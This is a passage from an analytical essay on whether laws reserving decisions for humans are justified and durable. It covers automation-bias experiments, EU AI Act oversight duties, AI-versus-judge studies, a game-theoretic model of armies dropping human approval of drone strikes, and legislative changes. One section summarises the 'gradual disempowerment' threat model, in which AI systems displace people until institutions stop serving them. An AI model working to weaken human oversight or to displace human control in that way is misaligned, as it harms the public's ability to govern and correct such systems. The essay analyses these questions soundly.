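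Similar results are appearing for language models. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed imaginary patients with advice from a language model. Half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. They scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those who received only correct advice. All 44 had already taken a course on using AI, which included checking its output.

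People also reject good advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists predictions from a system that was more accurate than almost two-thirds of them. The predictions did not improve diagnoses on average, partly because the radiologists gave too much weight to their own readings. Reviewers can therefore trust a system too little as well as too much, and a campaign against automation bias could lead them to reject more good advice.

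People may defer to advice whether it comes from a machine or a human. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants, and found no evidence that people followed an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the person concerned. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because a scandal over discriminatory checks on childcare benefits had just made them wary.

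Reviewers may share the biases of a discriminatory tool. Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy on hiring and lending decisions. The participants were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. This is a serious problem for laws that rely on human review to remove bias, because reviewers can't be expected to correct errors they don't recognize.

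Experiments like these leave out much of working life. *How Context Matters*, another article on the Polish program, criticises earlier research for concentrating on people's cognitive limits and neglecting their circumstances. A radiologist in a study has no backlog, no manager and no risk of being sued. These pressures could make real reviewers more or less careful, and the Polish evidence suggests that they can also keep reviewers from correcting mistakes they have spotted.

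### Green's objection, and who takes the blame

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials could depart from the output, and some required meaningful human input. Green argues against relying on any of these approaches:

1. The policies assume that people can find and correct an algorithm's mistakes.
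2. The evidence suggests that people usually cannot do this reliably.
3. The promise of oversight nevertheless reassures the public, so agencies can adopt tools that would be unacceptable on their own.
4. When such a tool causes harm, blame falls on the official who could have overridden it, and less on the managers and vendors who chose and built it.

Green proposes that before agencies use an algorithm, they should have to show that using one is appropriate for the decision and produce evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public could then review the proposal and reject it.

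In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails. This protects the system and its maker, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot switched off. Much of the commentary blamed the pilots, though years of automated flying had given them little practice for that situation.

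A later case fits her description, though the human overseer deserved some of the blame. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, while the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators had found that Vasquez was looking at a phone for much of the journey. A rule that excused every overseer would remove a reason to pay attention. It would be fairer to hold people responsible in proportion to what they could realistically have noticed and changed.

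Officials can take the blame for a machine's error, but a machine's recommendation can also shield them from blame, as it apparently did for the bail judges in Kentucky. Which of these happens probably depends on how much power the official has, since a clerk is easier to discipline than a judge.

The second step of Green's argument is the most open to dispute. Staff in Allegheny County did notice bad scores, and judges in Virginia softened a tool's harshness towards young offenders. Human review can work when the reviewer has independent information and enough time. But Green's conclusion doesn't require human review to fail everywhere. An agency that relies on it should have to show that it works there, and hardly any agencies have tried to do so.

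A human decider does more than catch errors, because a person can hear an objection and be held responsible for the result. But these benefits are a weak reason to use a tool that makes many mistakes. The more practical worry is that governments might follow only half of Green's advice, dropping the human reviewer as useless without adding the scrutiny that was supposed to replace them.

### What Article 14 asks of overseers

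Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
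- intervene in its operation or stop it.

Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Legislators can waive this confirmation requirement for police and border authorities where they consider it disproportionate.

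Article 14 mostly concerns what overseers are able to do. It does not require anyone to measure whether they catch mistakes, and "remain aware" is a weak answer to automation bias, given how the trained doctors in Pakistan performed. Levitina (2024) argues in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that both laws neglect the quality of oversight and the place of overseers in an organisation's governance.

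Article 14 of the EU's AI Act might conflict with a sensible Spanish safeguard. Officers in Spain can raise the risk level that VioGén assigns but not lower it, which prevents a tired officer from rationalizing a lower level of protection. The Act classifies police systems that assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime as high-risk, and VioGén is designed to make that assessment. If VioGén counts as AI, which is doubtful for a weighted questionnaire, officers should in principle be able to override it in either direction. The words "appropriate and proportionate" in Article 14 may leave room for Spain's rule.

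### Which remedies work

The most commonly proposed remedy is to have people record a first view before they see the output, and its effects are mixed. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this on 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether its advice was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. Committing to an answer seems to make people stick to it, so the method suits tools that are often wrong better than tools that are nearly always right. It also records how often the output changed someone's mind.

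Evidence on giving reasons is older and less direct. Linda Skitka and colleagues (2000) found that students made fewer automation errors in a simulated flight task when they expected to account for their accuracy or overall performance. Nobody seems to have tested in a real agency whether officials decide better when they must explain why they followed a recommendation as well as why they departed from one. The case for requiring both explanations still holds, but a language model can now write them in seconds. A requirement to cite a relevant fact from the file that the recommendation omits would be harder to fake, unless the official asks the same model to find one.

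The case for caseload limits rests mainly on arithmetic. If the Cigna doctor had spent five minutes on each of the 121,000 claims she handled in two months, she would have needed about 10,000 hours, which is more than 30 doctors would work in that time. Eticas cites research suggesting that Spanish officers relied more on VioGén when the pandemic increased their workload, but the research was not a controlled comparison. A limit would also change which cases are worth reviewing. Cigna used to pay many small claims because reviewing them cost more than the bill, and a cap on denials per doctor might have brought that practice back.

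Test cases have the best support, partly because airports have long used them. Software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, and the screener learns at once whether they missed one. This counters people's tendency to miss rare targets. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching cluttered images for a tool missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reviewers of a good algorithm face the same difficulty, because its mistakes are rare.

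An agency that plants errors in real files needs a way to catch the ones officials miss before they affect anyone. Planting errors also works only where a recommendation can be clearly wrong, as when an auditor swaps two people's incomes. Whether a hardship waiver should cover half the debt or all of it is a judgment call, so there is no clearly wrong answer to plant.

Training helps people check automated advice when it includes examples of the tool failing. Elin Bahner and colleagues (2008) had 24 students run a simulated control system with an automatic adviser. Those who had received wrong advice during practice later checked the adviser more thoroughly, though still not completely. Lectures on checking also seem to have led Pakistani judges to safer uses of JudgeGPT. Neither result shows that a trained official will keep checking after a year in which the tool was almost always right.

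The last option is to ban the recommendation. This makes sense when wrong advice does more harm than right advice does good. Suppose officials decide 80% of cases correctly on their own, 95% with right advice and 40% with wrong advice. The advice then improves their results only if it is right more than about 73% of the time. Few agencies know any of these figures for their own staff, so most can't tell whether the advice helps.

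A narrower ban would let a program give officials information about a person but not a conclusion. For example, it could show a Polish clerk that someone has been out of work for three years and has no driving licence, without assigning a profile. The evidence from Kentucky suggests that leaving out the conclusion would affect the clerk's decisions. But each case would take the clerk more work, and the Polish government had introduced profiling partly to cut costs.

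## Whether better AI removes the reason for a human decider

Test cases, caseload limits and training for reviewers all assume that a human decision is worth having. That is easy to accept while software makes mistakes that a careful person would catch. Once it rarely does, there is a simple argument for dropping the human:

1. A decision should go to whoever makes it best.
2. AI will make many of the reserved decisions best.
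3. A person with the last word will then add more errors than they remove.
4. So the law should stop reserving those decisions for humans.

The first premise is close to Moor's view, but Weizenbaum thought some tasks belonged to people however well computers performed them. The second and third premises are largely factual, and researchers have begun to test them.

### Whether AI makes the better judge

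The most direct evidence comes from two experiments on American federal judges that the law professor Eric Posner and Shivam Saran repeated with language models. In the earlier one, Spamann and Klöhn gave 31 judges an appeal based on a real case about a general who had supplied an army that committed war crimes. Some received a precedent that supported upholding his conviction, and others one that supported reversing it. The researchers also varied whether the defendant had worked for reconciliation after the war or publicly ridiculed the tribunal, which had little or no bearing on the legal question.

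For *Judge AI* (2026), Posner and Saran put the case to GPT-4o 100 times. The model mostly followed precedent and ignored the defendant's character, while the judges did roughly the reverse. They differed most when precedent supported the conviction and the defendant was sympathetic. In that situation, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, but only about 40% of the judges did. Law students who had taken the same test decided much as GPT-4o did. In 12 of 14 further tests with various models and settings, the models' decisions were also closer to the students' than to the judges'.

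The later experiment used a more ordinary case, in which a woman was badly hurt in a car accident. She could recover $750,000 for pain and similar harm under Nebraska law, but only $250,000 under Kansas law, which capped such damages. Klerman and Spamann asked 61 federal judges which state's law applied. Some judges imagined sitting in Wyoming, where a firm rule applies the law of the state where the accident happened. The others imagined sitting in South Dakota, where a looser standard applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the researchers took to mean the state where both parties lived.

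*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) reports that the judges gave the answer the researchers considered correct 52% of the time, while GPT-5 gave it in all 200 runs. Gemini 3 Pro also had a perfect score, but two older models did no better than chance.

The 52% figure makes the judges look worse than they were. Under the Wyoming rule, 10 of 13 were right. Under the South Dakota standard, only 22 of 48 were, but Posner and Saran doubt that this standard has a single right answer, because it lets a court weigh several connections with each state. Still, 14 of the 26 judges marked wrong under it made a plain mistake. They thought the two people lived in different states because they overlooked that, legally, what counts is where people lived at the time of the accident. If we accept the other 12 answers as legitimate, the judges were right in 44 of 61 cases, or 72%. They had only 50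 minutes and no clerks, so they might do better in a real case, but they could not do better than GPT-5, which had a perfect score.

Posner and Saran nevertheless doubt that the models are better judges. One reason is that GPT-4o decided like law students, and few people would want students to replace judges. Another is that judges who depart from the rules may be doing justice. In the accident case, 31% of the judges applied the Kansas cap, though the law called for it in 46% of cases. The sample is too small to rule out chance, but the judges may have been reluctant to take half a million dollars from an injured woman. Legal realists think this willingness to bend a rule keeps the law tolerable and helps it develop. The Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap in 2019, after the judges had taken part in the study.

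Such flexibility is hard to get from a model by asking for it. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to decide as a legal realist, it still upheld the conviction and added policy arguments for doing so.

Neither of these reasons is very strong. Students may be worse than judges at running a trial or assessing a witness, but better at applying a precedent to a written file. In the war-crimes case, the judges were harsher to a man who had mocked the tribunal, which is hard to defend as justice. Under the South Dakota standard, 17 judges avoided the cap, against the researchers' reading of the law. If they did so out of concern for the victim, none of them said so in their reasons, so nobody could have challenged that motive on appeal.

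A better reason for doubt is that both experiments used questions with known correct answers, which few important disputes have. New York's bail decisions came close, because the law told judges to consider only whether a defendant would flee, and an algorithm can predict that better than judges can. Researchers can only compare a model's prison sentences with the sentences judges give. The claim that AI will decide best is therefore well supported where the law sets a clear test, but nobody can confirm it where people disagree about what a good decision is.

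### What the last word costs

When an official reviews an AI system's yes-or-no decisions, each override either corrects an error or introduces one, so overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right. Suppose a system gets 950 of 1,000 cases right, and an official reviews them all and overrides 100. If the system was wrong in 20 of those 100 cases, the official corrects 20 errors and introduces 80. That leaves 950 + 20 − 80 = 890 correct decisions, so accuracy falls from 95% to 89%.

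The official in this example has some skill, finding 20 errors where 100 random overrides would find only about five. But when errors are rare, even a skilled reviewer will mostly override correct answers, and this gets worse as the system improves. If the system were right in 990 cases, an official who caught all 10 errors but also overrode more than 10 correct answers would still do more harm than good.

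This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose all 100 overrides turn a conviction into an acquittal, so the official frees 20 innocent people and 80 guilty ones. These overrides are worthwhile if convicting an innocent person is more than four times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. The English jurist William Blackstone put the ratio at ten to one. Unequal harms are a good argument for letting people override in only one direction, for example by calling off a strike but not by adding a target.

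Experiments suggest that people often make a better system worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the combinations. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results are spread) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations where AI was better alone, while adding AI raised it by 0.46 where people were better alone.

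Two tasks in the analysis show both patterns. In spotting fake hotel reviews, AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, AI was also right 73% of the time, people 81%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

Studies of generative AI show the same pattern. For *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone had AI agents find and pool results from 420 papers. On average, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but trailed the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. Published experiments also test older systems than the current ones, and a stronger system leaves a reviewer fewer errors to find.

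The design of the experiments may explain part of the loss. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the 74 papers behind the 2024 study, found that most of the experiments had given participants little chance to learn from the results of their decisions. Where people received both explanations from the AI and feedback on the outcomes, people working with AI tended to outperform both people alone and AI alone. Explanations without feedback were associated with losses. This is encouraging for doctors, who often learn what was wrong with a patient, but less so for judges, who get no such feedback on the sentences they impose.

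*AutoAnalysis* also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This supports reserving a particular question for a person, such as whether repaying a debt would cause hardship, rather than giving them a general power to overrule the AI's answer. Averages also hide days when a faulty update or an attack cuts a system's accuracy from 95% to 60%. Someone should be able to stop the system on those days, but that does not require a person to revise its answers on ordinary days.

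### Judgment by an equal

*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* sets aside ethics and law and asks why a human should be involved at all if AI is more accurate. But the main reasons to doubt that the best decision-maker should always decide are ethical and legal.

The most familiar of these reasons is answerability. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and Van Domselaar, 2025) links the right to an explanation with a person's ability to contest a ruling. According to the University of Chicago Law School, Posner objects to AI judges partly because a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. But the human judges in the war-crimes case had the same fault, since the defendant's character influenced them and none mentioned sympathy. As with hardship waivers, answerability is a reason to reserve decisions for humans only until institutions can explain and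 defend what their systems do.

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson offer a reason that would survive such progress. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), they accept that machines may come to outperform people. Their argument is roughly this:

1. In a democracy, people govern one another as equals.
2. Those who judge others should therefore be open to judgment themselves, under the same law.
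3. A juror who convicts someone could one day be the defendant, but a machine could not.
4. So a machine's verdict, however accurate, is not judgment by an equal.

"Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment" (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2019) argues that those who judge others should be subject to judgment themselves. It concludes that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. This argument does not depend on what a machine can understand, unlike the dignity argument against autonomous weapons.

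One difficulty is that the roles seldom reverse. A federal judge is unlikely to face a charge of drug possession, though the law would allow it. The argument also seems to apply to a parking fine, where few people care whether an equal judged them. It is most convincing when the state condemns or imprisons someone, because the person who decides has to accept a law that could do the same to them.

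A separate reason for keeping a human decider is that authority depends on consent. This argument rests on Moor's distinction between the ability to make a decision and the power to make it. Courts get that power from a constitution, which a community could amend to give the same power to a machine. The argument is therefore about who may end a reservation, not whether it should be permanent. Posner and Saran doubt that voters would agree to the change, because people now influence the courts by fighting over appointments. With AI judges, they would presumably fight over training data and updates, which are much harder to follow than a confirmation hearing.

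### Volokh's contest

The law professor Eugene Volokh defends AI judges in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019). He argues that we should evaluate the result, not the process that produced it. He proposes a contest in which evaluators compare opinions written by a program and by human judges, without knowing which are which. If the program's opinions are at least as persuasive and it is secure against tampering, he thinks we should in principle accept it as a judge, even though it reaches its decisions without human judgment.

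GPT-5 would probably do well in such a contest. Posner and Saran found its opinions clear, accurate and well written in every case. But a language model, like a good lawyer, can write a persuasive opinion for either side. Evaluators who read only the opinion in favour of the winner may not notice that the loser should have won. A fair contest would also have to test the decisions, for example by changing facts that should not matter and checking that the result stays the same.

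Volokh's contest does not answer Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument, because nobody can tell from an opinion whether its author could ever stand trial. But it suggests a strong reply. Suppose juries wrongly convict 40 of every 1,000 innocent defendants and an AI court would convict 10. Insisting on judgment by an equal would then convict 30 more innocent people, most of whom would surely have preferred the machine. Equality can justify a small loss of accuracy, but it is hard to see how it could justify a loss this large. Nobody knows the real rates, because courts seldom learn which defendants were innocent.

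### Seeming fair and being fair

Another common argument for human judges is that the public would not accept machines. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* that ordinary people see proceedings before an AI judge as less fair than those before a human judge, but that some measures, such as giving litigants a hearing before the AI, can narrow the gap.

In a newer study, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 7,651 participants, who assessed decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. The decisions were made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. Overall, participants thought the third arrangement was as fair as a purely human decision, even when the review was minimal. Human review completely closed the gap in perceived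 fairness between algorithmic and human decisions among White and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals.

Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal human oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. Their participants judged a description of a procedure, so the study can't show whether the procedure treated anyone fairly. If a judge signs a wrong recommendation without reading it, the defendant suffers the same injustice whether or not the public is satisfied with the procedure.

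People obey the law partly because they think its procedures are just, so perceived fairness still matters. But it is a poor argument for having a human really decide, because a person who barely looks at the file reassures most people equally well.

### Which reservations depend on competence

Whether better AI undermines the case for reserving a decision for humans depends on whether anyone could show that AI decides better, and whether there would still be a reason to have a human decide if AI were better. The table gives rough answers for the main decisions and some narrower ones.

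| Decision | Could anyone show that AI decides better? | Would a reason for a human remain? |
|---|---|---|
| Small claims under a clear rule | Largely | Weak, if parties can get a human rehearing |
| Bail | Partly, from what released people do | Some, because the decision can mean jail |
| Hardship waivers | Partly | Until agencies can explain and defend the system's choices |
| Criminal verdicts | Seldom, since the truth rarely emerges later | Strong, unless the gap in accuracy is large |
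| Prison sentences | No, without agreement on what a sentence is for | Strong |
| Killing in war | For recognising targets, but not for weighing "excessive" harm | Disputed |
| Nuclear launch and starting a war | No, because there are too few cases | Strong |
| Making law and voting | Only for predicting effects or preferences | Strong |

The case for reserving small claims and hardship waivers for humans rests mostly on competence and on what institutions can explain, so legislatures should be willing to drop these reservations as the evidence improves. Similarly, Posner and Saran think AI might resolve low-stakes disputes governed by mechanical rules, subject to review by human judges. Bail is a harder case because, although software may predict the risk better than a judge, the decision can jail someone who has not been convicted of anything.

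The case for having humans identify targets also depends on competence. If software confused trucks with rocket launchers less often than soldiers do, requiring a soldier to identify each target would kill more civilians. But it would not follow that software should decide how many civilian deaths are acceptable in order to destroy a launcher.

Nuclear launch is unusual because nobody can run 1,000 crises to measure how often an AI decides correctly, so even an AI that excelled at everything else would remain untested at this. Better AI would not remove the need for human voters either, because even a perfect forecast of how people will vote does not count as casting their votes.

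Supporters of reserving a decision for humans can weaken the rule by defending it with a reason that better AI would remove. If a legislature reserves prison sentences for judges because software makes mistakes, it gives its successors a reason to repeal the rule when the mistakes become rare. Better software would not remove the reason if the legislature instead reserved them because a person who is subject to the same law should answer for locking someone up.

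## Whether reservations can hold in practice

Whether a reservation will last is a separate question from whether it is justified, because a legislature may drop one that still has good reasons behind it or keep one for decades after the reasons have gone. A reservation can be repealed, survive in substance, with a person still making the decision, or survive in form only, with a person signing whatever the machine proposes. Most pressures on reservations lead first to survival in form only, because repeal usually takes a vote, while a review can become a formality simply because officials are busy.

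### How reservations wear down

Armies feel the pressure from faster rivals most directly. Suppose 600 cheap drones each find a target within the same hour. Ten operators could approve the targets at a minute each, but one operator would have six seconds for each. An army that buys more drones must train more operators, spend less time on each target or stop requiring approval. Enemy jamming adds to the pressure, because a drone that needs approval can't attack once it loses its radio link.

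The United States wants very large numbers of drones. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a new command, due to begin operating by October 1, 2027. Its mission is to build cheap uncrewed systems rapidly and win the "cost exchange" with an enemy. Directive 3000.09 would do little to slow this, since it does not require a person to approve each target.

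Parties to a civil dispute can avoid a rule that reserves rulings for human judges by taking the dispute out of court. Two companies that want a quick ruling, for example, can choose AI arbitration. The court's rule stays in force but covers fewer disputes, and the court may lose the wealthy litigants who would have lobbied for more judges. This option exists only where the parties can choose the forum, so a defendant in a murder trial cannot use it.

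Backlogs can gradually weaken a rule that reserves decisions for humans. Suppose ten benefit officials each work 40 hours a week and together receive 1,000 applications a week, which leaves 24 minutes for each. Applicants then start using language models to write applications and appeals, and the number doubles. If the office hires nobody, each case gets 12 minutes. If it buys software that drafts the decisions, the officials can keep up by reading less. The rule still reserves the decisions for officials, and the managers may not think of themselves as having chosen to reduce human review.

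Lawyers can also stretch a rule's wording to fit a new system. An American commander can exercise "human judgment over the use of force" by choosing where and when drones may find and attack targets, though many people would take those words to mean looking at a target. Stretching can also strengthen a rule, as when the EU Court of Justice in SCHUFA read "decision" broadly enough to include a credit score.

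The last pressure is that people lose skills they stop using. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to spot growths in the bowel. Before the clinics introduced AI, doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it. The study was not randomised, so differences between patients may explain part of the fall. If the effect is real and extends to other work, reservations will become harder to defend over time, because officials who rely on recommendations will get worse at checking them. New judges and caseworkers may never acquire the skill, since many learn by writing the kind of drafts that software now produces.

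### Two armies and a human approval rule

Suppose two rival armies each require a person to approve every target. If only one army drops the rule, it gains 3 points from acting faster and its rival loses 3. An army that drops the rule also loses 1 point, because its weapons will sometimes hit its own troops or start a fight that nobody wanted. If both drop the rule, neither is faster than the other and each loses 1 point. The table gives army A's result first.

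| | B keeps approval | B drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps approval | 0, 0 | −3, 2 |
| A drops approval | 2, −3 | −1, −1 |

If B keeps its approval rule, A gets 2 by dropping its own and 0 by keeping it. If B drops its rule, A gets −1 by dropping its own and −3 by keeping it. A therefore does better by dropping its rule whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, both drop their rules and get −1, though both would prefer the 0 they would get if both kept them.

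Both armies drop the approval rule when the advantage of speed, *g*, is greater than the harm from dropping it, *c*, and both keep it without any treaty when *c* is greater. This may help explain why governments promise human control over nuclear launch more readily than over drones. A mistaken launch could destroy the country that made it, while a country whose submarines can retaliate later gains little by firing a minute sooner. With drones, much of the harm falls on foreign civilians, and an army that gives their deaths little weight will underestimate *c*.

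An agreement to keep human approval helps only if each side can detect cheating. Suppose inspectors have a probability *p* of catching a cheat early enough for the other army to drop the rule as well. The cheat gets 2 with probability 1 − *p* and −1 with probability *p*, which averages 2 − 3*p*. That average is less than the 0 each army gets by complying if *p* exceeds two-thirds. In general, complying is better than cheating if *p* exceeds 1 − *c*/*g*. Inspections can be imperfect, but they have to improve as speed becomes more valuable.

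The main difficulty in enforcing a requirement that humans approve attacks is detecting violations early enough. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether a drone needs human approval to attack, because the same drone can operate either way. An army could also switch the requirement off on the first day of a war. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies keep tamper-proof records of their attacks, which inspectors could examine if somebody alleged a breach. Such records could expose routine cheating in a long conflict, but they would come too late if the first battle decided the war.

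The armies may also restrain themselves if they expect to meet again and can see what the other did last time. With these payoffs, an army that cheats gains 2 once and then loses 1 in every later round, so restraint is the better choice if each army expects more than two further rounds. These conditions fit recurring border clashes better than a single war for survival.

### Whether institutions still need people

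The game assumes that each country has leaders who would prefer to keep human approval. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, the conference version of a paper better known as "Gradual Disempowerment", give a reason to doubt that institutions will go on caring what people prefer:

1. Economies, states and cultures have served human interests fairly reliably because they could not thrive without human participation.
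2. AI will become a more competitive alternative in almost all the roles that people fill, so decision-makers will face pressure to involve fewer people.
3. Institutions that no longer need people will have less reason to serve them, and formal controls such as voting will weaken too.
4. Losses in one area will speed up losses in others, as when economic power shapes political decisions, until people can no longer recover their influence.

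If this is right, reservations matter beyond the cases they cover, because a government that needs human judges, soldiers and caseworkers still depends on people who can refuse to cooperate. But needing a few thousand judges does not make a state depend on its millions of other citizens. Reservations also need voters, unions and officials with enough power to defend them. On this argument, many reservations will probably remain in law after they stop constraining anyone, because nobody will need to repeal them.

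*Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, questions whether humans were ever in control. An individual has almost no bargaining power against a united society, but people rarely collude well enough to unite in this way. The post predicts that AIs in China and America won't collude much either, and that checks and balances will last. This is a good reply to fears of a conspiracy, but the argument made by Kulveit and colleagues doesn't depend on one. Competition among employers protects workers, and that protection ends when no employer needs to hire, even without collusion.

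*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* accepts that ordinary citizens could lose influence, but doubts that everyone would. On this view, the people who run a few powerful states and AI companies would keep their formal power, and truthful AI advisers would warn them if they were about to lose it. They are also few enough to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The essay's rough guess is that, if developers solve the technical problem of aligning AI, the disempowerment of all humans is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. It adds that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake.

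This objection is more persuasive, but it uncomfortably suggests that reservations are more likely to last where powerful people want to keep them. Presidents will want to keep the power to order a nuclear launch, and legislators will want to keep their votes on bills, but a benefit claimant's right to a human caseworker has no defender as powerful.

A third objection is that people will resist. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the loss of influence worse but none that slows it, such as political conflict or people's tendency to push back when they feel pressured. Jedlička thinks the expectation of advanced AI could disrupt society before the technology arrives. Recent legislation in some places gives this objection some support.

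### What legislatures have done so far

Britain has loosened its rule on automated decisions. On February 5, 2026, section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the British version of the GDPR. According to Chambers' *Key provisions of the Data Use and Access Act 2025*, the restriction now covers only significant decisions based entirely or partly on special category data, such as data about health or religion.

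A British lender can therefore let software refuse a loan based on income and payment history, as long as it tells the applicant and lets them contest the refusal and reach a person. If the software also uses medical records, the restriction still applies. Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* lists this among the changes that make up Britain's largest divergence from the EU's GDPR since Brexit. The change amounts to an open repeal of most of the prohibition, though the old rule already had exceptions. The new test of "meaningful human involvement" may partly compensate by making it harder for companies to escape the remaining safeguards by adding a token reviewer.

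The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to loosen the EU's rule on fully automated decisions is not yet law. The member states' draft of May 27, 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026) restored the wording that gives people a right not to be subject to such decisions. But it kept a clarification that a company may automate a decision "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it.

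That clarification could matter more than the restored wording. If "necessary" has its ordinary meaning, a bank with experienced loan officers can hardly say that it needs software to decide. With the clarification, the bank could automate its loan decisions even though the prohibition stayed in the text. The member states have agreed their position, but White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks on the final law can start only after the European Parliament settles its own. The existing Article 22 therefore remains in force for now.

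Several American states have tightened their rules on health insurance. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to deny, delay or change care on the ground of medical necessity. That person must consider the patient's medical history and circumstances, which would rule out the batch denials that ProPublica described at Cigna. But the law sets no minimum time for a review, so regulators would have to find out what the doctors actually did. An Arizona law passed in 2025 requires the insurer's medical director to use independent judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

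These laws also leave out many patients. State insurance law generally does not apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, and these plans cover most Americans who get insurance through work.

New laws may be strengthening reservations less than their number suggests. Italy, Virginia and the United Arab Emirates have also added reservations recently, but many of the new rules require a human to make the decision without specifying how much that person must do. The British change, meanwhile, removed an obstacle to automating whole classes of decisions about loans and jobs. Legislatures seem most willing to loosen rules that make mass decisions expensive, and to tighten rules after a scandal or when a profession asks.

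### What might hold them in place

A reservation is hardest to repeal when it is written into a constitution. To abolish the Dutch rule on prison sentences, both chambers of parliament would have to pass an amendment, wait for an election, and pass it again by two-thirds majorities. But this protects only the text of the rule. A government that cannot change the rule has more reason to work around it, for example by giving every judge a finished draft of the decision.

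Professions can defend a reservation for longer than voters can, because their members' jobs depend on it. Doctors' interests largely matched their patients' when the California Medical Association sponsored SB 1120, but a profession's interests do not always match the public's. American railway unions kept firemen on diesel locomotives, which have no fire to tend, until an arbitration board ruled in 1963 that the railways could phase out most of the jobs. Judges would be defending a reservation in much the same way if they fought to keep signing rulings but not for the time to read them.

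Public opinion is firmest on weapons. In an Ipsos survey of 28 countries published in 2021, 61% of people opposed lethal autonomous weapons and 21% supported them. About two-thirds of the opponents said such weapons would cross a moral line. Yet states have not agreed on a treaty governing them.

Attitudes to other decisions are less predictable. Also in 2021, a survey by IE University in Spain found that 51% of Europeans favoured giving some parliamentary seats to an algorithm. Both surveys predate today's language models, so opinion may have changed. Chen and colleagues' experiments suggest that voters might stop a government from abolishing human judges but not insist that those judges have time to think.

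Britain's proposed "Manchester Compact" would protect human control in a different sense. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced it on November 30, 2026, and hopes to secure agreement on it during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
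- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves the public, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham's main worry is AI that improves itself without human direction, and none of the four aims reserves a particular decision for a person. A country could let software decide every benefit claim and still comply, as long as somebody could notice a fault and intervene. The independent checks might eventually provide experience with the kind of verification the two armies lack, but the proposal applies them to AI developers. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants the agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home.

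### Telling the endings apart

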